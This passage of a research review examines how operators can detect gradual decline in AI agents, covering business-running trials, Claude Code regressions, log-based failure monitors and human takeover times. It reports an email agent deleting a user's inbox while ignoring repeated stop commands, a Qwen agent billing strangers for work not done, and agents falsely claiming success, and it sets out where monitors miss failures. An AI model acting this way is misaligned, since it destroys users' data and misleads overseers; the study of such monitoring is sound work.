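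In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of degradation. In the 2025 experiment, every leading model cut its daily tool use sharply after about 120 days.

The best score is still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A low score alone doesn't show decay, because an agent could perform poorly all year, making a quarter of the possible profit in both January and December.

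Steady tool use is weak evidence of steady competence, because an agent can send as many emails in December as in January but get worse deals. A better test would compare the price it pays for the same product early and late in the year. The suppliers would have to bargain equally hard at both times, which an experimenter could arrange only in a simulation.

### The forgotten attendance policy

Andon Labs also put an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of a real shop in San Francisco, with $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy.

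Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna then lost track of the policy. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

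The policy was still in storage, unlike a rule that a summary has deleted, but nothing prompted Luna to look there. A fresh session would not have helped unless it loaded the policy. An operator could test for this failure by periodically asking the agent what its rules are, without telling it where to look, and comparing the answer with the stored policy.

The case is less clear as evidence of decay because Stan does not say when Luna last applied the policy, and Luna may have been lenient from the start. Andon Labs also combined its reminder with a question about the worker's future, which may have suggested the answer. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, told reporters that a human manager would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, but his judgement concerns management style as much as memory.

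### Losing money without decaying

In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models ran 15 real businesses and all of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. The models chose their own business ideas and built their own websites. They could advertise online but could not approach strangers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

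| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Final profit is a poor measure of competence here, and it doesn't show whether competence fell. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, but it also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude's funeral-programme business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, at $338, and the largest loss, at $503. A new business normally pays for advertising before it sells anything, so even a good manager could have been losing money after three days.

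To find decay, Andon Labs would have to compare similar work at the start and end of the trial. Sales are too rare for this. If each of the 12 sales was equally likely to fall in either half of the trial, a split of nine to three or more uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Advertising clicks are more frequent, but the share of clicks that lead to a sale also depends on the hour, the day and the approach of Christmas.

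Activity levels are also hard to interpret. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. In Vending-Bench, long periods of waiting accompanied failing businesses. But GPT-6.2 Astra's result suggests that doing little can be the cheapest option, so a monitor that treated inactivity as decay could flag a sensible decision.

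One of the seven agents, Qwen 3.8, behaved worse as the trial went on. It sent so much email that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. The block changed Qwen's circumstances, so we can't tell from the record whether it would have sent false invoices on the first morning if email had been unavailable then.

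### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless. In April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the harness. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which gives developers direct access to the models.

| Change | In effect | Effect within a session |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Lower quality from the first turn |
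| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Lower quality after an hour's idleness |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Lower quality from the first turn |

Only the bug made a session get worse as it went on. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the harness deleted old reasoning at every later turn. A message sent while Claude was using a tool also counted as a new turn, so the harness deleted reasoning that Claude still needed for the current job. The fault lasted until the process ended, so restarting Claude Code would have cleared it, but would not have undone the other two changes.

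The bug also caused cache misses, because each deletion changed the text that the harness sent to the model and the system could no longer reuse its cached copy of earlier input. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Monitoring cache misses among resumed sessions would have given a measurable warning without anyone having to judge the quality of the code.

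Anthropic's code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated checks all missed the bug, partly because it occurred only in idle sessions. Staff missed it in their own use because they were not running quite the same product as customers. An unrelated internal experiment with message queues made the bug hard to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external versions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

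The instruction about shorter replies, which limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers, passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Losses of that size are hard to detect in ordinary use. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a CUSUM with the earlier threshold needs about 3,400 graded tasks to detect the change.

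Anthropic knew from its own tests before release that medium effort was slightly less capable. It accepted the loss in return for faster replies, then reversed the decision after users objected. In this case, monitoring had worked, but the company had misjudged how much the decline mattered to users.

### What the session logs recorded

The most detailed evidence from users came in a GitHub issue that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed in early April 2026. Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's account of the episode, and posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The report, which Claude wrote, covers 6,852 files from Vanik's own sessions, with 234,760 tool calls, mostly from work on a compiler.

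| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can break nearby code or duplicate something that already exists. The logs do not include graded results, so they can't show how often these errors occurred. The interruptions are the closest thing to a grade, because in each one the user saw something wrong and stopped the agent.

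These signals are useful because they occur often. By the delay approximation, a CUSUM tuned to the rise in unread edits from 6.2% to 24.2% would raise an alarm after about 55 edits, which is less than a day's work at the early February rate. The real delay would be longer because edits in the same session resemble one another.

Vanik also built a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. It searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and prompted Claude to keep working if it found one. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and never before then.

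The zero for the good period may only mean that the hook did not exist yet. Vanik added each phrase in response to a particular incident, and the report calls the hook unnecessary during that period. A fair comparison would require searching the old logs for the same phrases and dividing the matches by the number of times the agent tried to stop. The published daily counts add up to 176 and the category counts to 149, although the total is given as 173.

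Some of the hook's matches may not have been faults, because it counted every mention of an "existing bug" as an excuse, and large programs do contain old bugs. One user who replied to the discussion of Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said Claude had correctly identified such bugs in his projects.

### The cause that Laurenzo inferred

Laurenzo argued that Anthropic had reduced how much Claude reasoned and had concealed this by hiding the reasoning from users. The logs show that Claude's reasoning began to disappear from saved sessions on 5 March and was gone by 12 March. They also suggest that the median length of a reasoning block had fallen from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February, before any reasoning was hidden. The analysis estimated the length of hidden blocks from each block's coded signature, which had closely tracked the length of the text when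 it was visible.

Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed the display and did not affect how much the model reasoned. Saved sessions no longer contained the reasoning text, so an analysis of them could mistake missing text for missing reasoning. He offered two other explanations. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had begun letting the model decide how long to reason on each turn, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort.

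Later, Cherny read five transcripts from another user who had complained. That user's sessions were all set to high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Cherny found that Claude had invented details, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it produced no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. This supports Laurenzo's view that too little reasoning was harming the work, though not her explanation of the hidden text. Five transcripts chosen by a dissatisfied user can't show how often Claude answered correctly without reasoning.

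Neither side's explanation fits the dates well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and then changed much less. The drop came more than two weeks before Anthropic's first listed change and before any reasoning was hidden. Adaptive reasoning fits the date better, but Anthropic's report does not list it among the three causes. The arrival of Opus 4.6 also fits, and a new model may simply work differently from its predecessor.

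Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler. In early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The percentages in the report imply about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 14,900 in the 16 days from 8 March. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so the baseline for normal behaviour comes from a small, early part of the record.

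A change in the kind of work could lower the number of files an agent reads per edit without any loss of competence. Suppose an agent reads seven files per edit when it changes old code and one when it adds to new code. If the share of edits to old code dropped from 93% to 17%, its average would fall from 6.6 to 2.0. Such an extreme shift seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, and it would not explain the extra interruptions so easily. But the analysis did not separate old code from new, so it is unknown how much of the decline came from a change in the kind of work.

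The report's most dramatic figure is an 80-fold rise in requests to the model, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, for about the same number of user prompts. The February figure cannot be complete, because it is far below the 5,608 prompts recorded that month and a prompt normally needs at least one request. The estimated cost increase, from $345 to $42,121, relies on the same records.

The analysis also compares weeks rather than points within a session, so it can't distinguish an agent that starts badly from one that gets worse after several hours. Researchers could use the same logs to compare, for each week, the share of unread edits in the first and last hours of long sessions. This would show whether the agent declined during a run and whether the decline became steeper after 26 March, when Anthropic introduced the bug.

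### The deleted inbox

Willison (2026) reproduces an account by Summer Yue, who used OpenClaw, a personal agent, to sort email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. When she gave the agent her real inbox, the amount of email triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost her instruction.

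The agent then started deleting Yue's email. Her screenshot shows that at 18:00 she asked what it was doing, at 18:01 told it not to do that, at 18:02 told it to stop, and at 18:03 wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she rushed to the computer it was running on.

Her explanation for the lost instruction is plausible, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues later produced the same failure in 30 of 100 test sessions. But the published account does not include the summary, and compaction was not the only difference between the two inboxes. A lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored her new instructions. Her messages may have waited in a queue while the agent finished its current turn, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. The screenshot is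 consistent with both explanations, which would require different fixes.

The small inbox was a poor test because it never filled the context. No matter how long the agent behaved well there, Yue could learn nothing about how it would behave after compaction. Anthropic's tests had the same weakness because they did not reproduce a session that had been idle for an hour. An informative trial has to include compactions, restarts and long pauses, even if the operator has to trigger them on purpose.

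### Missing comparisons

Production records are useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic says it was able to find the three problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Such examples can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is or whether it is becoming more common.

Complaints come mainly from people who have noticed a problem. Suppose 200,000 people use an agent that has not changed, and 1% of them have an unusually bad month by chance. Two thousand people could then honestly report that the agent has become worse. Publicity adds to the complaints by encouraging others to look for the same signs. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users trading anecdotes, benchmarks and theories online, including the suspicion that Anthropic was saving computing power, which the company denied.

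Laurenzo added that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. Their agreement makes it less likely that this was only her personal impression, but colleagues share projects, tools and conversations, so their observations are not independent. Users' experiments can also conflict. After Cherny suggested turning off adaptive reasoning, one user reported a huge improvement and another reported results as poor as before.

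A control group would help to separate these explanations. Anthropic could give a new version to half its users for a week while the other half keep the old one. Both groups would do a similar mix of work, and changes in workload, public mood or the season should affect them about equally. Anthropic has said that it will introduce changes that might reduce the model's intelligence gradually, with a longer trial period and more tests. A single user can make a smaller comparison by giving tasks with known answers to a fresh session and to a copy of the long-running one.

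An average over all sessions can still hide a fault like the idle-session bug. Suppose 10% of tasks come from sessions resumed after an hour idle, and the bug raises their failure rate from 5% to 15%. The overall rate rises only to 6%, and a CUSUM would need about 9,300 graded tasks to detect the change. A CUSUM on the resumed sessions alone would need about 130, which would arrive within the first 1,300 tasks overall. To set that up, the operator would have to know beforehand that idle time mattered, or run separate monitors for many conditions and accept more false alarms.

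## Tests of monitors that read agent logs

A monitor that reads an agent's log can raise an alarm while the agent is still working, before anybody grades the result. Most of the monitors that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 were designed to predict whether a run will fail, not whether the agent is getting worse. The tests show how much warning a monitor can give from a log, but only partly whether that warning would reveal decay.

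### Hard tasks and failing runs

Researchers usually evaluate a failure predictor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1. Researchers often report values between 0.85 and 0.94 for recent monitors.

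Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a predictor can get a high AUROC without reading the log. In their example, an agent tries two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But because it gives every attempt at a task the same risk, it can't separate the attempts that fail from those that succeed. In two large collections of runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to calculate the AUROC were between runs of different tasks.

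They therefore also calculated the AUROC within each task, comparing only attempts by the same model. The table includes two monitors that other researchers developed, Automata and EarlyEval.

| Predictor | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, without the log | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Log features after 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Log features after 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
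| Automata, after 1 turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval, before the first action | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

The within-task score is closer to what a decay monitor needs, since decay means doing worse at comparable work. It was higher later in a run and lower for stronger models. Across 17 models on one benchmark, the weakest model's failures were fairly predictable (within-task AUROC 0.83), but predictions for the two strongest models were no better than guessing (0.44 and 0.49). If that pattern holds, these monitors will be least useful for the agents that people trust with the longest jobs.

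Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to see when stopping a run that looks likely to fail would help. With a fixed token budget, stopping flagged runs increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

*Divergent Paths* (2026), however, reports that simple classifiers can separate successful from failed attempts at the same task, on three benchmarks and with three models. The method learns from labelled attempts at that task, so it suits a job that an agent repeats every night better than one it does once.

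### Loops and failed tool calls

To find loops, a monitor reduces each action to a signature, such as the tool's name and main arguments, and counts signatures that repeat or alternate. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) also records whether each step brings in a new source or new evidence, as a rough measure of progress. It treats a series of steps that add little as a sign of stagnation, not proof of a mistake. For example, an agent may have good reason to check repeatedly whether a slow program has finished.

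*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the better-tested alarms of this kind. The paper's agent, which used Qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 of 361 tasks on a desktop computer. At each step, the monitor combines six signals, including how many tokens the agent writes, how new the screen's contents are, and how often the agent's reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles". It adds up the results across steps with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) and sets its alarm threshold using only successful runs.

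The alarm was set to flag at most 10% of successful runs. It flagged 6.6% of them and caught 42.3% of failures. The median alarm came 31 steps before the run ended, in runs of up to about 100 steps.

Much of this signal comes from run length, because failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. On finished runs, the total number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.80 and a score combining eight signals had 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. As a live alarm, the combined score caught 41% of failures in a stricter test, compared with 34% for a token count with a similar false-alarm rate. The main results come from one run of each task, so they can't show how much of the monitor's performance came from recognising hard tasks.

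The alarm worked best when the agent struggled for a long time. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% of those in the web browser, and none in the media player or in document editing. The failures it missed were typically short, had little repetition, and ended with the agent confidently claiming success.

Failed tool calls are even easier to count. The tool error rate is the share of tool results marked as errors. A related check looks for malformed calls, such as those with a missing parameter. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a monitor withheld an agent's answer when it found this kind of execution error. Of the 139 answers it withheld, 85% were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers.

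That advantage disappeared when the harness showed the model which parameters each tool required. Malformed calls became rare, the check fired on only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random selection. A harness update can therefore remove a warning sign without making the agent's reasoning more reliable.

Dubey proposes a stricter check: every figure an agent states must match a tool result it received. This needs no second model, but identifying the figures can be difficult. One component of the monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found numbers with a pattern that also matched list numbering and parts of dates. Only 24% of the answers that component withheld were wrong.

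### The mix of tools

A change in the mix of tools an agent uses may show a change in method, like the drop in file reads per edit in the Claude Code logs. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix in two runs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when the runs have no tools in common. If an agent's actions go from 60% reading, 30% editing and 10% testing to 30% reading, 60% editing and 10% testing, the divergence is only about 0.07, even though the share of reading has halved and the share of editing has doubled. To detect such a shift, an alarm would need a threshold so low that ordinary changes in the work could easily trigger it.

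To compare the order of actions, they divide the edit distance between two sequences (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) by the length of the longer sequence. When models repeated the same task, the mix of actions varied much less than the order. The mix is therefore the steadier baseline, and a monitor that compares sequences has to tolerate large differences between healthy runs.

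### Stated confidence

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. They tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of difficult research questions. Confidence at the last step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Measures based on the probabilities the models gave to their words did worse throughout, and combining the measures did not help.

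Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. One agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over the first four searches, then rose to 85 at the next step, when it found the right man. An alarm triggered by confidence below 60 would have interrupted the agent just before it succeeded.

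Their scores compare runs on different questions, so some of the 0.85 may come from the model recognising hard questions. They also measure progress as a share of the run's final length, which an operator doesn't know while the agent is working.

Rabanser and colleagues asked their 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. They separately measured how well this confidence matched the success rate (calibration) and how well it distinguished successes from failures (discrimination). An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

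Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which an operator needs to decide which results to check, generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks. It did not improve on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The models gave their ratings only after completing the task, so the test does not measure lead time.

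An agent's claim that it has finished is much less informative than a confidence rating. In the desktop tests by Kumar and colleagues, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs. It had a way to declare failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model, even though it wrote in its reasoning during some failed runs that it was stuck. Asking for a confidence rating may reveal doubts that a completion message omits.

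### A second model as judge

Another approach is to give the log to a second language model and ask it whether the agent is making mistakes. The main early test, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), introduced the Who&When dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

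The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The table shows the average accuracy over the two types of system in the dataset, both when the judge was given the correct answer to the task and when it wasn't.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
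|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method found the right step only slightly more often than a random guess. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not solve the problem. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and a current one might do better.

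The experts also found the work hard. They spent about 84 hours on 184 annotations and were at first unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Wang and colleagues later found that the first fault often came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive.

Who&When tests diagnosis after a failure, when the judge can read the whole log. Judging a run in progress is harder. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no training for the task, a sample of 200 partial runs and asked it to predict whether each would fail within three steps. It did no better than a simple statistical anomaly detector, and it needed a model call for every step. Kumar and colleagues showed a model single screenshots and asked whether something unexpected had happened. Its AUROC was 0.497, about the same as guessing at random.

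### Training a monitor on partial runs

A monitor trained on past runs can do much better than an untrained judge. PrefixGuard turns each step into a short record of the action, tool and result, and passes the records to a small neural network that updates its risk estimate after every step. It learns only from whether past runs succeeded, so nobody has to label individual steps.

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on four benchmarks, with a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs. It caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods caught as many, but usually just before the run ended. In one 20-step example, PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13, while the agent was repeating repairs to a phone without changing the network setting that caused the fault.

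The test runs came from 17 agent designs and 39 models, so part of PrefixGuard's accuracy may come from recognising weak models and hard tasks. EarlyEval also looked useful until Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. Natural failures seem to be much harder to spot than planted ones. Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of about 0.88 on faults that Dubey had planted, but between 0.44 and 0.55 over the first thirty steps when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested it on 67,074 programming runs.

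Labelling the training data is also difficult. If a run goes wrong at step 40, labelling every step as failing trains the monitor to treat 39 good steps as bad. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by labelling a run as failing only from the first serious error that the agent does not correct.

### Internal activations

When an operator runs an open model, a monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether the run will fail. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed from the Start* that probes could predict failure from the first round of interaction. Their method checks the probe's prediction at several early rounds, with thresholds set so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, survives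 all the checks. This saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best single check.

An agent has done very little after one round, so the probe may be detecting that the task is hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two other open models that had attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times. Within a task, the average AUROC was about 0.51 for both. The activations did reveal which software project the task came from and how long the run was. Their test could have missed a weak signal, but a strong signal is unlikely for these models in the first ten turns.

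Neither study tracked activations over weeks of work. A model's activations depend on the text it receives, so they might show that an agent's context has drifted from its original task. To detect this drift, an operator would need to compare them with activations from a healthy agent at the same stage of similar work.

### The Agent Stability Index

Unlike most of these monitors, the Agent Stability Index is meant to measure gradual decline. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposed it for systems in which several language-model agents work together. It combines twelve measures in four groups:

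| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests, stability of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, the parameters passed to them |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages needed to hand over a task, whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length, new types of error, how often people intervene |

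Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index is a weighted sum of the average measure in each group. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the index covers a moving window of 50 interactions. It signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath reports that, in a simulation of 847 workflows, drift reduced task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%, and became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath states clearly in the abstract and methods that the workflows are simulated, but the discussion is easier to misread as describing working agents because it refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months and to data from financial services.

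A simulation can show what would follow if agents drifted in a certain way, but the size of the decline depends on the simulation's assumptions. Rath's finding that three remedies together reduced drift by 81.5% also depends on such assumptions. These results are not evidence of how often or how quickly real agents decay.

The index is a usable proposal, but averaging can hide a serious problem. If all three measures of behavioural boundaries fell to zero and the other nine stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and there would be no alarm, even though people could be correcting the agent constantly. An operator would do better to track the rate of human intervention separately, since it is the closest of the twelve measures to a graded outcome.

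The short baseline is also a weakness. A healthy agent that uses a certain tool in 10% of interactions has a 12% chance of not using it in the first 20, and its later use would look like drift. The index also measures change, not harm, so an agent that found a better way to do its job could set off the alarm.

Tests on live systems are still small. In *ADE-PRF*, Liu (2026) combined 20 signals into a health score and ran it on six agent profiles for 15 days. Over 99% of the eight-hour forecasts came within 10 points of the later score on a 100-point scale. But the forecasts predict the score, not whether the agents' work was correct, and there were only two episodes of degradation. About three quarters of the time, one of the forecasting methods was too optimistic, which Liu defends as a way to avoid worrying operators.

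### Known-answer test tasks

Known-answer tests measure competence more directly than the other signals in a log, but they take up working time. If one task in 20 is a test and the failure rate on tests rises from 5% to 10%, a CUSUM with the earlier threshold needs about 446 tests to detect the increase, by which time the agent has done nearly 9,000 tasks.

Choosing sensitive tests greatly shortens the time to detection. Suppose an agent fails a certain kind of test 1% of the time when healthy and 20% of the time when degraded. The CUSUM would then detect the decline after about 21 tests, or some 430 tasks in all. Good candidates are tasks that rely on abilities that tend to decay, such as recalling a rule from the first day or using a figure from a long list. The operator can look for them by giving the same tasks to fresh agents and to agents at the end of long runs.

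The tests must not change the agent they measure. An agent that keeps notes may write down the answer and look it up next time, which would raise its score even as its competence fell. As with tests for lost rules, the operator can prevent this by testing a copy of the session. Stored answers also go out of date. To find out whether an agent is using a supplier's old price, the operator has to ask the agent for the current price and check its reply with the supplier.

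### False alarms when decay is rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if few runs decay. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 runs decay, and that a monitor flags 90% of the decaying runs and 5% of the healthy ones. It would flag 180 decaying runs and 490 healthy ones, so about 73% of its alarms would be false.

- Of the 200 decaying runs, the monitor flags 180.
- Of the 9,800 healthy runs, it flags 490.
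- Of the 670 alarms, 180 are true, which gives a precision of 27%.

Nearly three in four alarms will be false. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision only to 29%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.8% would increase it to about 50%.

Precision on a benchmark can be misleading because it depends on how often runs fail. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, about 20% of runs failed. The alarm flagged 42.3% of the failed runs and 6.6% of the others, which comes to some 30 true alarms and 19 false ones, a precision of 61%. If only 2% of runs failed and the alarm's rates stayed the same, precision would be 12%.

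A second monitor improves precision if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. If it had the same accuracy and examined the 670 flagged runs, it would confirm 162 of the true alarms and about 25 of the false ones, raising precision from 27% to 87%. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would confirm all 670 and precision would stay at 27%.

### Shared blind spots

Two monitors that rely on the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. When given the right content, the agent completed the task almost perfectly. Its behaviour looked normal both times, so no monitor of repetition, timing or tool errors could have distinguished the two runs.

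The problem is worse when a monitor uses the agent's own account of its work. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran for 23 days with a summary of its recent success rate, costs and failures added to its prompt at every cycle. The success rate came from a log that a language model wrote after each cycle, so it would rise if the agent wrongly believed it had finished a job and the log repeated the error. Brady presents the system as a case study and does not measure how well it detected decline.

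Sources outside the agent's context, such as a test suite, a supplier's records or a second sensor, provide better evidence. But detecting a problem doesn't fix it. The system detected a problem in about a third of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but its response never removed the faulty state.

### Baselines that age with the agent

A monitor that defines normal behaviour by the agent's recent past can absorb a slow decline into its baseline, as DDM and the Kalman filter do. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises evenly from 5% to 10% over 10,000 tasks. A monitor that compares the latest 1,000 tasks with the previous 1,000 has to detect a rise of half a percentage point, while chance alone typically moves the difference by more than one point. The failure rate in the last 1,000 tasks is 4.5 points higher than in the first 1,000, which is easy to detect.

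A monitor with a fixed baseline flags every legitimate change. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, the false-alarm rate tripled. They recommend recalibrating the threshold on successful runs after such a change.

Somebody has to verify that the runs used to recalibrate the monitor succeeded. In the original tests the agent claimed success in 331 runs, and 64 of those claims were false. At that rate, if an operator relied on the agent's claims, nearly one in five of the runs used as examples of normal behavior would be failures. A small, fixed set of tasks with known answers provides a constant point of comparison when the model, the harness or the work is new.

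### The shortage of labelled declines

To measure detection delay, researchers need runs in which they know when the decline began. Who&When marks a single decisive error in each failed run, and most other datasets record only whether the run succeeded. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose a drift measure based on how strongly each message shapes the next one. They acknowledge that they have not tested it on any labelled change, so they report no false-alarm rate or detection delay.

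Research on behaviour over time is also scarce in general. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by main concern. Only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time, compared with 105 about its behaviour.

Researchers could build a suitable test set by giving agents long series of equally difficult tasks and grading each one. In some runs they would introduce a fault gradually, for instance by letting more and more of the agent's notes go out of date from a recorded point onwards. Other runs of the same length would show no decline, so a monitor could not score well just by flagging long runs. The set would also need some natural declines, because a monitor that finds planted faults may miss natural ones, as Dubey's did.

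## When to hand back to a human

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or an automatic fallback can act on it in time. Most measurements of how people take over from a machine come from automated driving, where the car signals the driver to resume control and researchers time the response.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 groups and test conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives some of the differences they found within studies.

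| Condition | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

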